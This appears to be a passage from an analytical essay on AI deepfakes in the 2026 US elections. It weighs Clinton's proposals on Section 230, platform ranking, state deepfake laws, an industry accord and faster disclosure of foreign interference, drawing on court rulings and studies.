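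Many of these ads looked more like cartoons than forgeries. PolitiFact attributes six AI ads against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, to the group Citizens for Sanity. One showed him as a dishevelled street preacher with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". Other ads were more realistic. In March 2026 the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released one in which a fake Talarico talks to the camera for more than a minute, and Daniel Dale of CNN quoted an assessment of it as "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes *The New York Times* on Republican ads that used AI to place other Democrats beside Clinton. Her prediction about her own likeness had come true, though in a way she had not described.

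Spending is a poor measure of how much deepfakes affect voters. The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* cites a deepfake of Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer that Republicans posted during a government shutdown. An NBC News poll a week later found that 52% of voters blamed Trump and the Republicans in Congress, while 42% blamed the Democrats. This suggests that the video did not greatly change opinion, but one national poll cannot show whether the Republicans would have done slightly worse without it.

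The foreign case that best fits Clinton's warning is a video that appeared on 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas. In it, a supposed former student accused Talarico of misconduct. Zyon Lewis, the man the video claimed to show, told Lead Stories that he was not the person in it. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day before X suspended the account, and researchers traced it to Storm-1516. The group had made much the same accusation against Walz two years earlier. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Talarico video was probably AI-generated.

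The following morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users who asked about it. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, did too, citing pages that did not mention the matter. Reliable reporting on a new lie may not exist for hours, and a chatbot that draws on whatever is online can then present the lie as an authoritative answer. Clinton and her guests had talked about AI as a way to make falsehoods and social media as the way to spread them, but in this case AI also helped spread one.

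Chatbots do better with falsehoods that have been around for a while. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center also found chatbots consistently resistant to election conspiracy theories. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, which makes them unreliable for voters who want to check whether a video is real.

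Another fake from that October closely resembled what Watts had described. It was a one-minute report, supposedly from a Cleveland television station, that four former staffers had accused the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown of sexual assault. Lead Stories found that the station had broadcast no such report and that the audio was AI-generated. The makers had combined a trusted logo with a synthetic voice and had no need to imitate Brown.

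Chertoff had feared that fake videos of rigged voting would set off another attack like the one on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Rumours of fraud did spread widely in November 2026, but those described in Open Measures' *After the Vote* came from real power cuts, machine errors and misread voting data. They lost much of their force once Trump said he was willing to accept the results.

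## What she asked of platforms and governments

Clinton thought American law let platforms spread falsehoods without being held accountable, and she was mostly right. She asked for an end to Section 230, changes to ranking software, laws against election deepfakes, a public agreement among companies and quicker release of intelligence. Some of these measures would do much less than she hoped.

### Section 230

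Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. It also protects a service that removes material it finds objectionable. Federal crimes and copyright claims are among the exceptions.

Clinton did not always call for full repeal of Section 230. At Columbia she first said that it "has to go", then told Schmidt that Congress should "dramatically" revise it if it did not eliminate it completely. By October she was calling for repeal again. She never said what revision she had in mind, though one could keep the protection for hosting a post and drop it for promoting one. According to Aspen Digital's transcript, she granted that Congress had "a very good reason" for the immunity, because nobody in the 1990s knew whether platforms would turn out to be more like utilities or publishers.

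Suppose a user makes and posts a deepfake of a Senate candidate taking a bribe. The candidate can sue that user for defamation. As a public figure, she must prove that the user knew the video was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was, which is easy enough when the user made the video. She cannot sue the platform, even if it showed the video to millions of people and refused to take it down, and she generally cannot sue people who merely shared it. If the user is anonymous or lives in Russia, then in practice she has nobody to sue.

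After repeal she could sue the platform too, but she would still have to prove that it knew the video was fake or was reckless about whether it was. A company that hosts billions of posts knows nothing about most of them, so it would risk liability only if she sent it good evidence of the fake and it left the video up. Repeal would therefore mainly make platforms respond to complaints.

Repealing Section 230 would do nothing about falsehoods that damage nobody's reputation, such as a fake video of a riot at the border. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that speech does not lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. The government usually has to show something more, such as fraud or defamation. Much of what Clinton complained about in 2016 would stay lawful even without Section 230.

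In *Hillary Clinton Wants To Repeal Section 230*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Brown (2024) argues that repeal would give companies a strong incentive to suppress lawful posts. In the bribery example, a platform that receives the candidate's complaint must decide whether the video is genuine. Wrongly keeping it could cost the platform millions, while deleting it costs almost nothing, so the safe course is to delete it. A candidate who really had taken a bribe could send the same complaint about a real video, and the platform would have the same legal incentive to delete it, which would strengthen the liar's dividend.

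Repeal might also have the opposite effect from the one Clinton wanted. In 1995 a New York judge ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, and Congress passed Section 230 largely in response. If courts went back to that rule, a company could reduce its risk by moderating less.

Brown is less convincing when she compares platforms to the phone company and the postal service, since neither selects strangers' messages and pushes them to millions of people. Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers that kind of recommendation. The Supreme Court avoided the question in 2023. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a "blackout challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it, because the recommendation was the company's own speech. In 2025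 the federal appeals court in Richmond ruled that Section 230 protected Facebook from a suit over how it had ranked racist material.

Section 230 protects companies only for content that someone else supplied, so it probably does not cover sentences that a company's own chatbot composes. Google would have a weaker defence for the AI Overview that repeated the accusation against Talarico than for an ordinary list of links. There is little case law on this. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement, and a Georgia judge ruled for the company in 2025 on ordinary defamation grounds.

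Congress had not repealed Section 230 by December 2026, although politicians in both parties dislike it. Brown notes that Trump and Harris both campaigned against it. But its critics disagree about whether platforms remove too little content or too much, so a bill that satisfies one group will alarm the other. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but did not expect them to move quickly.

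### Ranking and the abuse of women

Ranking software predicts which posts a user will react to and shows those first, so posts that provoke anger tend to do well. Schmidt said at Columbia that social media companies earn more when people are more engaged, and that outrage engages them. Clinton thought companies could stop rewarding "virulent" content and still make enormous amounts of money. Schmidt's account suggests that few would try it unprompted. He did cite Reddit, which closed whole forums devoted to hate speech and, he said, had better discussions as a result.

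Clinton said this content particularly targeted women. She blamed online misogyny for fear among women in politics, journalism, universities and entertainment, and for some violence against them. Jourová added that women were disappearing from public life in Europe, and that parties that recruited women to win votes then failed to defend them.

Experiments suggest that how a platform changes its ranking matters a great deal. Before the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Over three months, the Facebook users saw less uncivil material but more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tried something closer to Clinton's idea in 2024. They gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension that found posts expressing hostility to political opponents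 and moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but so was the length of the experiment. Neither experiment was designed to measure abuse of women.

An American law regulating how platforms rank posts would face a constitutional objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this also applies to software that ranks posts only by users' behaviour, the kind Clinton criticised.

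The European Union has gone further with its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, and to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Hajdu told the Columbia audience that the act's country-by-country reports had let researchers see for the first time what platforms were doing in languages such as Slovak. The European Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and poor access for researchers, not for ranking.

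Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers pornographic deepfakes of a candidate but not other deepfakes, such as one that shows her taking a bribe. It probably would not apply to the Russian film with a Clinton lookalike either, because that film used an actor, and the act covers only real intimate images and ones made by technological means.

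### Laws against election deepfakes

Clinton told Benson that she was "a huge fan" of Michigan's work and hoped a company or foundation would help turn it into a model for other states. Michigan makes it a crime to distribute a deceptive AI image, recording or video of a person within 90 days of an election, if the distributor knows it is false and intends to harm a candidate by deceiving voters. A clear label is a defence. A separate law requires a disclosure on political advertisements made with AI.

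Benson gave the example of a text message falsely warning a voter to stay away from a polling place because of a shooting. The deepfake law covers pictures and sound that misrepresent a person, so it would not clearly apply to that text, though older voter intimidation laws might. Benson admitted that disclosure was "still not sufficient". Michigan was also recruiting religious, business and sports leaders to pass on reliable information.

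Lindenbaum explained that the Federal Election Commission mostly regulates campaign money. She said it could at best cover one candidate's use of deepfakes against another unless Congress gave it more power. The advocacy group Public Citizen had asked the commission in 2023 to write a rule on deceptive AI content, and the commission received more than 2,000 comments.

The commissioners declined in September 2024, by three votes to one with two abstentions according to the AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. They voted five to one for an interpretive rule instead, which explains how they read the existing law but binds nobody. As the FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) sets out, that law has two bans, and both apply whatever technology is used:

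- A candidate or a candidate's agent may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them.
- Nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party in order to raise money.

A deepfake by a private citizen or a Russian group that asks for no money falls outside both. Public Citizen's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* accused the commission of being ready to "punt". Lindenbaum and her colleague Shana Broussard defended the compromise in the FEC's *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 USC 30124* (2024), where they pointed to the states as leaders and doubted that a "rogue actor" would obey a disclaimer rule. In May 2025 the commission lost the quorum it needs to make rules or impose penalties.

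Regulators used older telephone laws to penalize those involved in the New Hampshire robocall. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that a cloned voice is an "artificial" voice under a 1991 act, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use one. It later fined Kramer $6 million for disguising where the calls came from, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried them, agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

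More than two dozen states now have election deepfake laws. Many apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before a vote, according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. In 2024, California passed two of the most ambitious, and Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025.

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Pew Research Center's *Judge strikes down California law restricting AI deepfake content during elections* (2025). Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode the whole law. Clinton's request to repeal Section 230 would matter most here, since a state could then try such a law again, though it would still have to answer the free-speech objections that X and the other plaintiffs also raised.

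AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deepfakes and let anyone who received one sue for damages. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Harris's voice, challenged the law. Judge Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024). In his final decision, *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he accepted that deepfakes can influence voters and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also be the least restrictive way to serve that interest, and he found that AB 2839 was not.

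The ruling's criticism of the law's drafting is persuasive. AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. It also required parodists to label their work, and it covered content "likely" to do harm, whereas defamation and fraud have stricter requirements. Mendez suggested that California could limit the law to lies about when, where and how to vote, or allow only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

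Mendez was too optimistic about the alternatives. A defamation suit filed in October will not be over by election day. He also cited evidence that X's crowd-written Community Notes and its chatbot, Grok, could correct falsehoods on a large scale, but in the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, most chatbots could not recognise AI-made media. California's expert had warned that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter them. Mendez replied that the state had to show that other methods would fail, and it had not tried them.

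Hawaii lost a similar case on 30 January 2026. Its law banned people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports. Judge Shanlyn Park held that the law discriminated by content and speaker. These were trial-court decisions, which do not bind judges elsewhere, so they left Michigan's law in place. But they suggest that a broad ban will be hard to defend in court and that a narrow one will not cover many of the fakes Clinton feared. For example, a law limited to lies about voting procedures would not have covered the Talarico video.

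In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, after 40 attorneys general had objected to an earlier ten-year version, according to the Arkansas Attorney General's *Attorney General Griffin Applauds Removal of AI Regulatory Moratorium* (2025).

### A pact between companies

Clinton asked Schmidt whether AI companies and platforms could make a public agreement to prevent harm before the election. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, had already promised to develop ways of detecting and marking deceptive election content, to respond to it on their services and to tell the public what they were doing. The accord was voluntary, did not require anyone to remove a deepfake and set no penalty for breaking a promise.

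Much of it depended on provenance marking, which comes in two main forms. Under the C2PA standard, the software that makes a file attaches a record of its origin and a digital signature tied to the file's contents. If someone alters the file, the signature no longer matches. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot or using a program that discards it. The other form, a watermark, is a faint pattern hidden in the image or sound itself. It is harder to remove, but a platform needs the right detector to find it. Agranovich hoped that WhatsApp could pass such marks along without anyone reading users' encrypted messages.

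Both forms help honest companies identify their own output, but neither helps much when a forger uses software that leaves no mark, because most genuine files are unmarked too. Hajdu asked what would happen if a company in Moscow or Beijing produced an unmarked fake 24 hours before a vote, and nobody at the event had a good answer.

Schmidt supported Clinton's idea but doubted it would happen, because companies and politicians could not agree on what counted as harm. He also said that companies let their lawyers handle such matters, and lawyers avoid commitments. His own proposals were more specific:

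- Platforms should check that account holders are real people, as Uber checks its drivers, even if they never publish the names.
- They should record where content came from and who spread it.
- They should publish their algorithms, and the law should hold them to what they publish.
- Congress should narrow Section 230, because companies respond to the fear of lawsuits.
- Children under 16 should not be on social media.
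- Anyone who wants a kind of content banned should define it precisely enough for an engineer to act on.

Identity checks would work better than watermarks against the 500 invented voters Schmidt had described. They would also create a list of users that a hacker or a government might obtain, which is a serious risk for dissidents. Schmidt had also recommended more human moderators, and Clinton asked how to avoid the "sweat shops" in poorer countries where people already did that work.

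The companies that signed the accord had a mixed record. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. X had also signed, yet in July 2024 its owner, Elon Musk, shared Kohls's fake Harris advertisement without saying it was a parody. In 2025 the Brennan Center reviewed the companies' performance and criticised the accord for not requiring them to show results.

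Marking has also worked badly in practice. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Google's caution with its chatbot did not last either. Green said in 2024 that Gemini did not answer election questions and sent people to Google Search, but by October 2026 it was repeating the accusation against Talarico.

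### Telling the public sooner

At the end of her panel, Clinton urged governments to declassify information about interference as quickly as possible and "not ask for permission". People who learn about an operation early can keep it in mind when judging the operation's claims. She had reason to care about timing, because the Obama administration did not formally blame Russia for the stolen Democratic emails until 7 October 2016, when the recording of Trump and the first Podesta emails took over the news.

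Disclosure can expose an agency's sources, and a government may choose to release only the intelligence that helps its own side. Chertoff dismissed as "nonsense" another objection, that officials who warn platforms about disinformation are practising censorship. His view is fair when officials only share what they know, but less so if they press a company to delete lawful posts.

In 2024 American agencies did much of what Clinton wanted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published regular updates on foreign interference. In late October a staged video appeared that seemed to show someone destroying Trump ballots in Pennsylvania. The next day that office, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency blamed Russia for it. They responded about as fast to another staged video, of a supposed Haitian immigrant voting repeatedly in Georgia.

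The Trump administration then dismantled much of this system. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the cybersecurity agency put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the 2024 warnings. Officials argued that the offices were redundant or had helped to censor Americans. That argument does not fit the statements on the two staged videos, which publicly identified the videos' source and left people free to share them. In October 2026 outside researchers traced the Talarico video to Russia.

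On 30 November 2026, Clinton told the Little Rock Regional Chamber's annual meeting that America was not "stepping up to the plate" on AI guardrails (Platt, 2026, *US is not 'stepping up to the plate' on AI guardrails*). On election deepfakes, her criticism is fair to Congress but less fair to the states, several of which acted and then lost in court.
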